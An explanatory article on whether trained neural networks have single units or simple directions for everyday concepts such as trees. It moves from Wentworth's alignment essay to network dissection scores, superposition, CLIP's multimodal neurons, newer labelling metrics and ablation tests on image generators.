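# Do neural networks learn single neurons or simple embeddings for concepts such as trees?

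## The claim that networks have a neuron for trees

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. It learns from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside it should stand for. But researchers who examine trained networks have reported that some of those numbers track everyday things such as wheels, faces, dogs and trees. These reports bear on how well people can understand what a network has learned, and on the older question of whether a category such as "tree" exists in the world or only in the minds of the people who use it.

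A much-repeated version of the claim comes from *Alignment By Default*, an essay that John Wentworth posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in August 2020. He wrote that whole classes of networks have simple, identifiable embeddings of concepts like "tree". An embedding is the form a concept takes inside the network, and it is simple, in Wentworth's sense, if it amounts to the activation of one neuron, one channel, or one direction among a few neurons. As an example, he cited *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a study of image-generating networks. He also argued that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at. By 2021, people on LessWrong were repeating a shorter version, in which a single neuron is sometimes enough. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of Wentworth's work, lists as evidence both trees in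 image generators and the human chess concepts that researchers found in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

"A neuron for trees" can have several meanings, some much easier for a network to satisfy than others. The differences depend on how the network is built.

### Units, channels and layers

A neural network is made of units, which many writers call neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With this function and weights of 3 and −1, inputs of 2 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −1 and so an activation of 0. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training means running the network on examples, measuring its error, and shifting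 every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Three kinds of network are relevant to the question about trees. An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "church". An image generator takes a short list of random numbers and turns it, layer by layer, into a picture. *GAN Dissection* studies generators from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a second network learns to distinguish real photographs from generated pictures while the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network can't distinguish from photographs. A language model takes text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token.

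In an image network, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a small map of activations. Most such networks are convolutional, so each detector in a layer applies the same weights at every position of a coarse grid laid over the picture, producing one activation per position. Bau and colleagues use "unit" to mean a channel, and one of the layers they examined has 512 of them. If the grid were eight by eight, that layer would hold 32,768 numbers, and a "tree unit" would be 64 of those numbers, high wherever the picture has a tree and low elsewhere. The neat match between one unit and trees is therefore partly a result of how engineers design the network. Because they make the detector the same everywhere, the network never has to learn separate tree detectors for different parts of the picture.

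Language models have a similar repetition across the positions in a text. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Some layers move information between tokens, while others, called MLP blocks, process each token separately with the same weights. The units inside MLP blocks are the closest equivalent to the channels of an image network.

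### One unit, a few units, one direction

The table illustrates the three strengths of the claim with invented numbers. It gives the activations of four units in three imaginary layers, at a position where the picture shows a tree, a lawn, a timber house, a car or the sky.

| What is at the position | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0, 5, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Lawn | 3, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
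| Timber house | 1, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Car | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| Sky | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1, 3 |

Layer A has a tree unit in the full sense. Its second unit is 5 for the tree and 0 for everything else, so a reader can identify the tree without looking at the other three units.

Layer B has no such unit. The second unit is as active for the lawn as for the tree (it might detect green), and the third is as active for the timber house as for the tree (it might detect rough wood). But their activations add up to 6 for the tree and at most 3 for anything else, so the two units together distinguish the tree, although neither does alone.

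In Layer C, even a small set of units isn't enough to identify the tree. Every other row matches the tree's row in three of its four numbers, so a reader who left out any one unit would mistake something else for a tree. But adding the first two activations and subtracting the last two gives 4 for the tree and 2 for everything else. A fixed weighted combination of a layer's units like this is called a direction, because the four activations mark a point in a four-dimensional space and the weights mark a line through that space.

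Each of the three versions is a special case of the next. A single unit is a direction with one non-zero weight, and the recipe for Layer B is a direction with two. Wentworth wrote of a direction among "a few neurons", which covers Layers A and B but not a direction spread over the hundreds or thousands of units in a real layer. Much of the later research adopts the looser version, which allows such a direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the linear representation hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of networks. They define it to mean that the weighted sum approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. They find support for a weak form, in which some concepts have such directions, and substantial evidence against a strong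 form, in which all do.

In some parts of a network, the claim that a single unit represents trees has no definite meaning. Inside an MLP block, the fixed function acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual units special. The residual stream has no such function. Suppose that two numbers there are 5, 0 for trees and 0, 5 for cars. If an engineer rotated the axes by 45 degrees and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match, the numbers would be about 3.5, 3.5 for trees and about −3.5, 3.5 for cars, and the model would give the same answers as before. Trees would still have their own direction but would no longer have their own unit. Whether trees have their own unit in such a layer therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

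### Local and distributed codes

The two ends of this range are called local and distributed representations. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. They acknowledged that local representations are appealing because the machine's structure mirrors the structure of its knowledge, but complained that this appeal had led many people to assume that local schemes are best. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units, which also take part in many other concepts. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the "grandmother cell", an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

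The number of concepts is an argument against purely local codes. The world has a great many nameable things, and a layer with 512 units can give at most 512 of them their own unit. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) states that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Patterns across units can represent more things than single units can. Four units that are either on or off can mark four things locally, but they can form sixteen different patterns.

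Saving units this way can make scenes ambiguous when two things occur together. Suppose a layer represents a tree as 1, 1, 0, 0, a car as 0, 0, 1, 1, a house as 1, 0, 1, 0 and a road as 0, 1, 0, 1. If activations add up, a scene with a tree and a car gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and so does a scene with a house and a road, so the layer's activations can't distinguish them. This does little harm if such combinations are rare. Networks rely on roughly this rarity in what researchers call superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has units, in directions that overlap a little. In such a layer many units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

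How much superposition occurs in real networks is unsettled. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that superposition makes a network's own units "fundamentally uninterpretable". If that were true without exception, no network would have a tree unit. Barez and colleagues are more careful, calling superposition a hypothesis and noting that polysemantic units can arise for other reasons.

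A distributed code can be simple. In Layer C, all four units take part in marking the tree, yet a single sum reads it off. But a distributed code is harder to find. A researcher who expects one tree unit in a layer of 512 has 512 candidates to check, while one who expects a pair has 130,816 and one who expects a set of three has more than 22 million. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes the problem as exponentially harder if any joint collection of neurons could carry a feature, and raises the question of whether one can even determine that a representation is distributed. Failure to find a tree unit is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the concept, since the search may have checked units only one at a time.

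### Present and explicit information

Wentworth argues that a network doesn't have the concept of a tree merely because it contains information about trees or can predict what they do. He imagines a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation includes everything there is to know about the trees, and it would predict falling leaves and spreading roots as well as anything could, but it contains nothing that identifies which molecules make up a tree. To use it to answer a question about trees, someone would first have to supply that mapping, which is far from trivial.

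For image generators, the same point has a short proof. Bau and colleagues observe that the later layers compute the picture from a given layer's activations alone, so those activations must determine everything visible in the picture, including any tree. They therefore ask only how the layer encodes the tree, and they call the encoding explicit if the tree's appearance depends mainly on some of the layer's units and hardly at all on the rest. The proof does not carry over to classifiers, which start with the picture and may discard part of its information at each layer. A late layer of a network that sorts cats from dogs could have lost all information about trees in the background. Early layers keep nearly all the information in the picture, but in a form close to the original pixels.

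Information about trees can be present in a layer without being explicit. Suppose a layer has two units that are each on or off, and a tree is present whenever exactly one of them is on. The two activations together determine whether there is a tree, but no single direction separates the cases with a tree from those without. A weighted sum that exceeds some threshold when either unit is on alone must have both weights above that threshold. The threshold also cannot be negative, because the sum must not exceed it when both units are off. The two weights together then exceed the threshold as well, so the sum wrongly indicates a tree when both units are on. Reading trees from this layer therefore takes a further step of computation. With enough further steps, trees can be read from any layer that retains the information, so the claim that a network has a simple embedding for trees has content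 only because of the word "simple".

The comments on Wentworth's essay show how easily the presence of a concept in a network is confused with its presence in a single unit. Donald Hobson noted that the grass in the example picture was rather brown, so the unit might mark green things rather than trees. Wentworth replied that if the generator encoded only "green things", its adversary, a second network trained to detect fakes, could distinguish its pictures from real ones. Hobson granted that the concept must be somewhere in the network if the pictures are good, but he doubted whether this particular unit carried it, since the concept could be there in some complicated and indirect form. Wentworth called that plausible. He was right that good pictures of trees require information about trees, so their quality is evidence that the network contains the concept, but it doesn't show that one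 unit holds it.

### Two conditions for representing a concept

What would show it? The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, complains that researchers seldom say what they mean when they report that a network represents a human concept, and he proposes two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if

- the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
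- removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the work that the concept does in the model's predictions (functional role).

Freiesleben uses addition as an example. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve ordinary sums once the part is removed. These conditions match what he thinks concepts do for people. A child who has a concept can tell roughly what falls under it, and can use it to do things they otherwise couldn't. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Freiesleben expects perfect representation to be rare. Barez and colleagues define a feature in nearly the same way, requiring that its activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it.

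The pair can be used to judge all the evidence about tree units, at each strength of the claim. In Layer A of the table, a researcher tests the functional role by ablation, setting the second unit to zero and checking what changes in the output. In Layer B, the researcher has to set both relevant units to zero. With only the second at zero, the tree scores 3 and looks like the timber house, though it still stands out from the car and the sky. In Layer C, the researcher has to remove the direction by subtracting from each row the part that lies along it. The tree's 3, 3, 1, 1 becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, which is exactly the average of the other four rows after the same subtraction, so no weighted sum of the four units can separate the tree from them any more.

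This test has gaps, however. Freiesleben's coactivation condition doesn't cover what the unit does when there are no trees, so a unit that was always on would meet it. Barez and colleagues close this gap in their example of a neuron for the colour blue, whose activation has to be high for the word "blue", close to zero otherwise, and able to push the output towards or away from blue things. The added requirement matters because a polysemantic unit can meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for two concepts. If a unit is active for trees and for cars, and removing it impairs the network's handling of both, it passes the test for "tree" and for "car", but it is not a tree unit in any sense that Wentworth needs.

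Redundant units cause the opposite problem. Suppose that two units both track trees and later layers can use either. Removing just one changes nothing, so each fails the functional test alone, although the pair passes it. A negative result for one unit is therefore evidence against the one-unit claim, but not against the weaker versions. This matters in practice because Bau and colleagues found that objects in their generators tend to depend on more than one unit. Positive results are also limited. According to Barez and colleagues, a direction that reliably steers a model towards or away from a concept may not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

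Freiesleben interpreted the evidence to mean that networks learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, and he thought the case that single units store the human ones was very weak. He was writing mostly about classifiers, and thought generators were more promising because producing a picture requires a richer set of concepts than labelling one.

### Why trees are a useful test

The everyday category "tree" does not match any single evolutionary group. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, and a palm is closer to grass than to an oak. Tall plants with a single thick stem have evolved many times. A learner that groups them together therefore relies on how they look, how they grow or what people say about them, rather than on descent.

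Physical features do not define trees much better than ancestry does. Freiesleben gives having a stem, growing roots and being made of wood as examples of conditions that might define a tree, but many shrubs meet all three, and palms have no true wood in the botanist's sense. People can still recognize trees without a definition. Wentworth suggests showing someone five pictures of trees and then five more pictures, only some of which contain trees. People can usually tell which of the new pictures resemble the old ones, even if they would argue at length over whether "tree" is a natural category. He treats this ease as a first rough sign of a natural abstraction. It shows at least that people share a boundary they cannot put into words, so it makes sense to ask whether a network has learned the same one.

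Finding a neuron for trees means more in some networks than in others. A classifier learns from labels that people chose, so it takes on some of their ways of dividing up the world. Bau and colleagues studied generators trained on photographs of scenes, including the outsides of churches. They used the label "tree" only after training, when they compared the generators' units with regions that a separate network, trained on human labels, had marked as trees. A match therefore shows that a unit formed without the label agrees, to some measurable degree, with the boundary that people draw.

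## Matching single units to labelled objects in image classifiers

A direct way to look for a tree unit is to compare where a unit is active in an image with where people see trees. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison for image classifiers, a year before some of the same researchers studied the image generators that Wentworth cites. Until then, researchers had mostly looked at the pictures that made a unit most active and named what those pictures had in common. A person had to do this for each unit, and a large network has thousands. Network dissection instead scores each pairing of a unit and a concept from 0 to 1, and a computer can calculate these scores for a whole layer.

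### How network dissection scores a unit

The concepts come from Broden, a set of about 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five older collections. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat". The procedure for each unit is as follows.

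1. Run the trained classifier on every Broden image and record the unit's activation at each position of its coarse grid.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Every unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in the gaps smoothly, and keep only the regions above the threshold. These regions are the unit's mask.
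4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled region, and divide by the number of pixels that are in at least one of them.

The result is the intersection over union (IoU), Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where M is the mask, L is the labelled region, |·| is the number of pixels, and the sums run over the images. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the relevant type, such as texture samples when the concept is an object. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest IoU.

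Suppose the images have 10 million pixels in total, of which trees cover 5% (500,000) and the unit's mask covers 0.5% (50,000). If 40,000 of the mask's pixels fall on trees, the two regions together cover 50,000 + 500,000 − 40,000 = 510,000 pixels. The IoU is 40,000/510,000, or about 0.08, so the unit counts as a tree detector. A randomly placed mask of the same size would have about 2,500 pixels on trees and would score less than 0.005.

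### What people made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement using a version of AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to name scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Online workers had written a short phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other workers checked whether the phrases fitted. By this test, 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer were interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, classifies 114 of the 194 as object units. The rest were for textures (23), scenes (21), parts (16), colours (12) and materials (8).

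The figure of 194 depends on phrases that people wrote. When workers judged network dissection's automatic labels for the same units, they accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of the human phrases. So they accepted the automatic label for about 138 units, a little over half of the layer. The raters also saw only fifteen images per unit, all from the top of its activation range, so their judgments don't show how often a unit labelled "tree" stays inactive when a tree is present.

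Object units appear mostly in the later layers. In AlexNet's first layer, researchers found 57 of the 96 units interpretable, but 55 of those detected colours or textures. Networks trained to name scenes also had more detectors than networks trained to name objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene is made up of several objects, so detecting them helps to identify the scene. A network trained on scenes can develop a lamp unit even if its training labels don't include "lamp".

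The training task seems to strongly affect which detectors a network learns. Bau and colleagues also dissected networks that had learned without human labels, for example by reassembling scrambled pictures or colouring in grey ones. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the colouring network, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. This suggests that seeing many trees is not enough for a network to develop a tree unit. But these networks were also much weaker than today's networks that learn without labels.

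Units and concepts do not match one to one. By Freiesleben's count, up to 37 units in one network, a ResNet, match "airplane", while only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. The 37 could be copies of each other or could respond to different views of an airplane, and the shared label doesn't show which. Zhou and colleagues note that detectors for the same object often respond most strongly to different appearances of it. Conversely, one unit in another network, GoogLeNet, responds to both horses and dogs.

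### Why the scores are so low

Freiesleben mainly objects to how low the numbers are. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and he finds the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* shows top units from three scene classifiers, the best of which score 0.29 for "train", 0.22 for "dog", 0.17 for "airplane" and 0.14 for "house" and "plant". Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that changing it would not change the ranking of the networks. A stable ranking justifies comparing networks, but it doesn't show that a particular unit detects trees.

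Some of the shortfall arises because the mask covers only 0.005 of all pixels. If a concept covers a larger fraction q, its overlap with the mask is at most 0.005 and their union is at least q, so the IoU can't exceed 0.005/q. For trees at 5% of pixels, the maximum is 0.1, even if every pixel of the mask is on a tree, so the 0.08 in the example is close to the best possible score.

For concepts that cover less than 0.5% of pixels, the mask is larger than the concept, and the ceiling is q/0.005. This is probably the usual case, since an object concept in Broden appears in 491 images on average. If it fills a tenth of each, it covers about 0.08% of all pixels, and a perfect unit would score 0.16. The table gives the ceiling for concepts of several sizes and the share of the mask that must fall on the concept for the unit to pass. The figures are approximate because the mask may cover more or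 less than 0.5% of the images that count towards a given score.

| Share of pixels showing the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask needed on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The ceiling can explain low scores for concepts that cover much of the images and for very rare ones. By this definition, a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, as sky or walls might, could never have a detector. We would also need to know how much of Broden is trains to tell whether 0.29 for trains is mediocre or nearly perfect.

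The ceiling on the score doesn't justify the low cut-off. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, a unit passes even if 88% of its mask is on something else. The overlap is still about twelve times what chance would give, so the unit tracks the concept to some degree, but few people would call it a detector. The score also doesn't measure how the unit responds to trees outside its mask. In the example, even a perfect unit's mask covers only a tenth of the tree area, and the score would be the same whether the unit was moderately active or completely inactive on the rest.

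Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a bigger mask, and found that the labels drifted towards colours and textures. One unit's top 0.5% of activations best match paintings and another's best match horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both is "brown". They therefore prefer to keep the threshold tight, because it brings out what is distinctive about each unit. But the change in labels also means that these units pick out paintings or horses only at the top of their range, and respond to something much simpler below it. Donald Hobson had a similar suspicion about Wentworth's tree unit.

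### Selectivity below the peak

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the whole range of activations. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through an AlexNet trained to name objects, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. One unit is not a reliable detector for Monarch butterflies, even though 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarchs. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the set, and another 72 leave the unit at exactly zero. Lowering the activation threshold for counting a photograph as a Monarch includes more Monarchs but also more photographs of other things. At the threshold that best separates Monarchs from the rest, about 99% of the photographs above it show something else.

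That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the other photographs outnumber the Monarchs by about 580 to 1. Gale and colleagues also measure how well the threshold separates the two groups by subtracting the share of other photographs above it from the share of Monarchs above it. For this unit the difference is 0.82, so at least 82% of the Monarchs and at most 18% of the other photographs are above the threshold. The unit carries a lot of information about Monarchs, but its activation alone is a poor basis for concluding that a photograph shows one.

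None of the units separated its class as cleanly as the tree unit in Layer A in the previous section's table. In the best case, only 8% of the photographs in a unit's class activated it more strongly than every photograph of anything else. Gale and colleagues concluded that these classifiers have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they granted that how selective a unit must be to count as one is partly a matter of terminology.

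They also checked three of network dissection's successes, the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the three met an earlier study's standard that three quarters of a detector's top 60 images show its object. This result is less damaging than the one about butterflies, because Gale and colleagues used photographs with one label each. A bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else therefore counts against the unit. The same bus would count in the unit's favour under network dissection, which measures where in the picture the unit is active.

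### Pictures synthesised to excite a unit

Photographs of trees usually also contain leaves, grass or sky, and a unit that is active for trees could be responding to any of these. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by having a program generate a picture for the unit, starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels slightly to raise the unit's activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that the resulting picture is causal evidence, because the program added everything in it to make the unit more active.

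They combined such pictures with photographs, artificial test images and a close reading of the weights in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. For example, they found units for curves at particular angles, and a unit for dog heads that gets its input from separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads. After thousands of hours of this work, they believed that the typical unit, or in some cases a direction, is understandable.

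Olah and colleagues also describe a clear exception, a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call it polysemantic because the synthesised pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shape that all three share. The weights suggest how such units arise. One layer of the network has a car unit, which detects windows above wheels. The next layer has no car unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. This is superposition, and it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone who searched only the second of these layers would therefore wrongly conclude that the network has no car unit.

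Freiesleben distrusts the synthesised pictures. They vary with the starting noise and the program's settings, and three runs on one polysemantic unit produced hints of cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The pictures also look unnatural and ambiguous, so people can easily see the concepts they hope to find.

Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 pictures for each unit and asked paid participants whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for just 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 59% of the output units, each of which stands for one of the network's categories. Even when participants agreed about a unit in the convolutional layer, the name they gave matched its most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

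This is far below 194 units out of 256, or even the 114 that Zhou and colleagues counted as object units. But Zhou and colleagues used a network trained on scenes and showed people photographs, while Gale and colleagues used a network trained on objects and showed synthesised pictures. Only Gale and colleagues required four out of five people to see an object. The share of units that people can interpret depends heavily on the test procedure, so neither figure means much without it.

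### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, a network that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned to match images with text, whereas the networks discussed so far learned from a fixed list of categories or from simple puzzles. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in a convolutional version of CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different kinds of image. One unit in the second-to-last layer responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare this unit to a cell in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. They contrast it with a unit in Inception that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

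These units are better evidence for abstract concepts than anything in the older classifiers. A photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" share no colour or texture that would explain why one unit responds to both. A tree unit that responded to both photographs of trees and the word "tree" couldn't just be detecting green.

However, the same breadth makes the units a poor match for everyday categories. The Spider-Man unit responds to both spiders and the superhero, which people treat as separate things. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this unit to fire. The unit therefore influences the output, but it represents something like "money-related things", for which most people have no single everyday word.

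CLIP also recognizes things for which the researchers could find no unit. It can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco unit, nor any neat combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspect that the information is represented by a direction or in some more complicated form. They still found most of the units they examined readily interpretable, so a network can have many interpretable units and yet represent a particular concept in another way. Finding a Spider-Man unit in CLIP is therefore little evidence that it also has a unit for trees.

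### Whether people can predict a unit

Someone who understands what a unit does should be able to predict when it will be active. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tests people's understanding of units in this way. Online workers saw nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Across 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

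In that version, the new photographs were the most extreme in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the workers did much worse. They did worse still at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Synthesised pictures helped the workers less than photographs did even in the easy version, and with them the workers fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile. How well people understood a unit in the easy version also poorly predicted how much their performance would fall in the harder ones. As with Gale and colleagues' butterflies, a name that suits a unit's strongest responses may explain little about its other responses.

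None of the newer, larger networks had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the smallest of the nine with 6.8 million weights. The largest had 89 million, and two were versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images with text. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that a larger network might have enough units to give more concepts one each. Since they drew the units at random, their result describes the typical unit, and a network whose units are mostly hard to predict could still contain one that detects trees very well.

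### Unit labels in 2025 and 2026

Newer labelling methods allow a unit to have more than one meaning. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists several successors to network dissection, including one that labels units with combinations such as "cat OR dog" and another that uses weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Others get their labels from CLIP or language models, so they don't need images with every pixel labelled.

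As more methods appeared, so did more ways of scoring them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by damaging a correct set of labels and checking whether each score fell. In one test they deleted half of the labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow, and in the other they added extra labels, as if it were too broad. IoU, correlation and three other scores passed both tests. Many popular scores failed at least one, including those that use only a unit's strongest activations.

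Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that activates only for pets. If someone labels it "animal", every photograph that activates the unit fits the label, so a rater who sees only those photographs would give the label a perfect score even though it is too broad. The workers who approved the phrases for AlexNet's 194 units also saw only activating photographs, so they could have ruled out "car" for a tree unit but not "plant".

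The AUC score has the opposite weakness. It is the chance that a random photograph with the labelled concept activates the unit more than a random photograph without it, with ties counting as half. If 1,000 photographs include ten dogs and ten cats, and someone labels the pet unit "dog" instead of "pet", the IoU, counted in whole photographs, drops from 1 to 0.5. The AUC drops only to 0.995, because the ten cats are a tiny share of the photographs without dogs. So Freiesleben's objection holds against the 0.04 cut-off, but IoU itself is one of the more reliable scores.

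AUC is still used for recent networks. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by testing concepts on generated images. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the network processes them. The language model then sees how active the unit was and proposes a better concept, repeating this ten times. One unit was first labelled "pool table" but turned out to be more active for weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the labels the method found were missing from the predefined vocabularies. A search limited to a fixed list, as network dissection is, can therefore choose a wrong label because the right one isn't on the list.

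Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in a late layer of each of several networks, including convolutional ResNets, a vision transformer and DINOv3, a recent transformer that learns from images without human labels. The AUC averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 for every network, close to the perfect score of 1. But the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each photograph fits the label averaged only about 0.03 to 0.08, where 1 would also be perfect. A separate network estimated the fit, and its mistakes will have lowered the correlation somewhat. Still, we would expect a high AUC and a near-zero correlation if the labels described little besides a unit's strongest responses.

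The two transformers had the lowest correlations, about 0.03. Zaigrajew and colleagues took these units from the end of the residual stream, where single units have no special status compared with other directions. Some of the labelling work has moved from units to directions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels both the channels of two ResNets and features from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite CLIP's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

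## What happens when object units are switched off or on

A unit's activity can closely match the presence of trees without contributing to the network's output. To check whether it contributes, researchers force the unit to a chosen value and see how the output changes. This tests functional role, the second of Freiesleben's two conditions. Bau and colleagues ran such tests on image generators in the study behind Wentworth's tree example. Generators suit these tests because their output is a picture, so anyone can see whether the trees have gone.

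### The tree unit in a church generator

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens, living rooms or church exteriors. On their project page, they identify unit 365 in layer 4 of the church generator as one that draws trees, and they list others that draw grass (unit 14), domes (unit 43) and towers (unit 276). Layer 4 has 512 units, each of which outputs an eight-by-eight grid of activations.

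Bau and colleagues found these units with an adapted form of network dissection, using a segmentation network to mark the trees in generated pictures. They set the threshold differently than for classifiers, choosing for each pairing of a unit and a concept the value that made the unit most informative about the concept. This removes the limit that kept the classifiers' scores low.

The examples they show still reach only 0.34, for a table unit in a dining-room generator, and 0.29, for a sofa unit in a living-room generator. Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement, because a coarse grid can't trace the outline of a chair and the segmentation network makes mistakes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report that the segmentation network's average IoU on objects is 0.234.

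The labels came from a network, so Bau and colleagues checked them against human labels for layer 4 of a living-room generator. Between five and nine online workers saw the image regions that most activated each of the 512 units and described the unit in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the workers' labels were the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those units, and 104 of its labels matched the workers' word. Most of the others were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of workers then rated the 154 automatic labels, and 149 were accepted by most of the workers who rated them.

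One of the five rejected labels was for a unit that looked like a sofa unit to people who saw its top 20 pictures. Over 1,000 pictures it more often marked ceilings, so the automatic label was probably the better one. In another case the automatic method fell short, because it had no label for a unit that drew the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The check supports the labels where both the workers and the automatic method gave one, but 311 of the 512 units had no description that half of the workers agreed on.

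### Average causal effect

A generator computes a unit's activation before it produces the picture, so unit 365 can't be detecting a tree that is already there. But the unit could be active where trees appear without producing them, for example if it draws the shade under their branches. To test this, Bau and colleagues compare versions of a picture generated from the same random numbers. In one version they ablate a set of units by setting their activations to zero. In another they switch the same units on, using their average activation where trees appear. They leave the rest of the layer unchanged.

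The average causal effect of the set of units is the tree area with the units on minus the tree area with them off, averaged over many pictures. This difference is then divided by the usual tree area so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared. The table gives invented figures for a generator whose pictures are normally 10% trees. In this simplified example, the units are forced on or off over the whole picture.

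| Units forced | Trees with the units off | Trees with the units on | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 12% | 0.3 |
| B | 9% | 11% | 0.2 |
| A and B together | 5% | 14% | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The effect of A and B together is (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9, well above the sum of their separate effects, 0.5. When only one is off, the other largely makes up for it. Unit C could have the highest IoU of the three and still have no effect on trees.

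Because the effects of units don't simply add up, researchers can't find the best set by testing units one at a time. They also can't try every set, since a layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how far it is switched off or on, and adjust all 512 numbers together. If a unit's activation is 8, its "on" value is 12 and its α is 0.25, partial ablation reduces the activation to 0.75 × 8 = 6, and partial insertion raises it to 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8 = 9.

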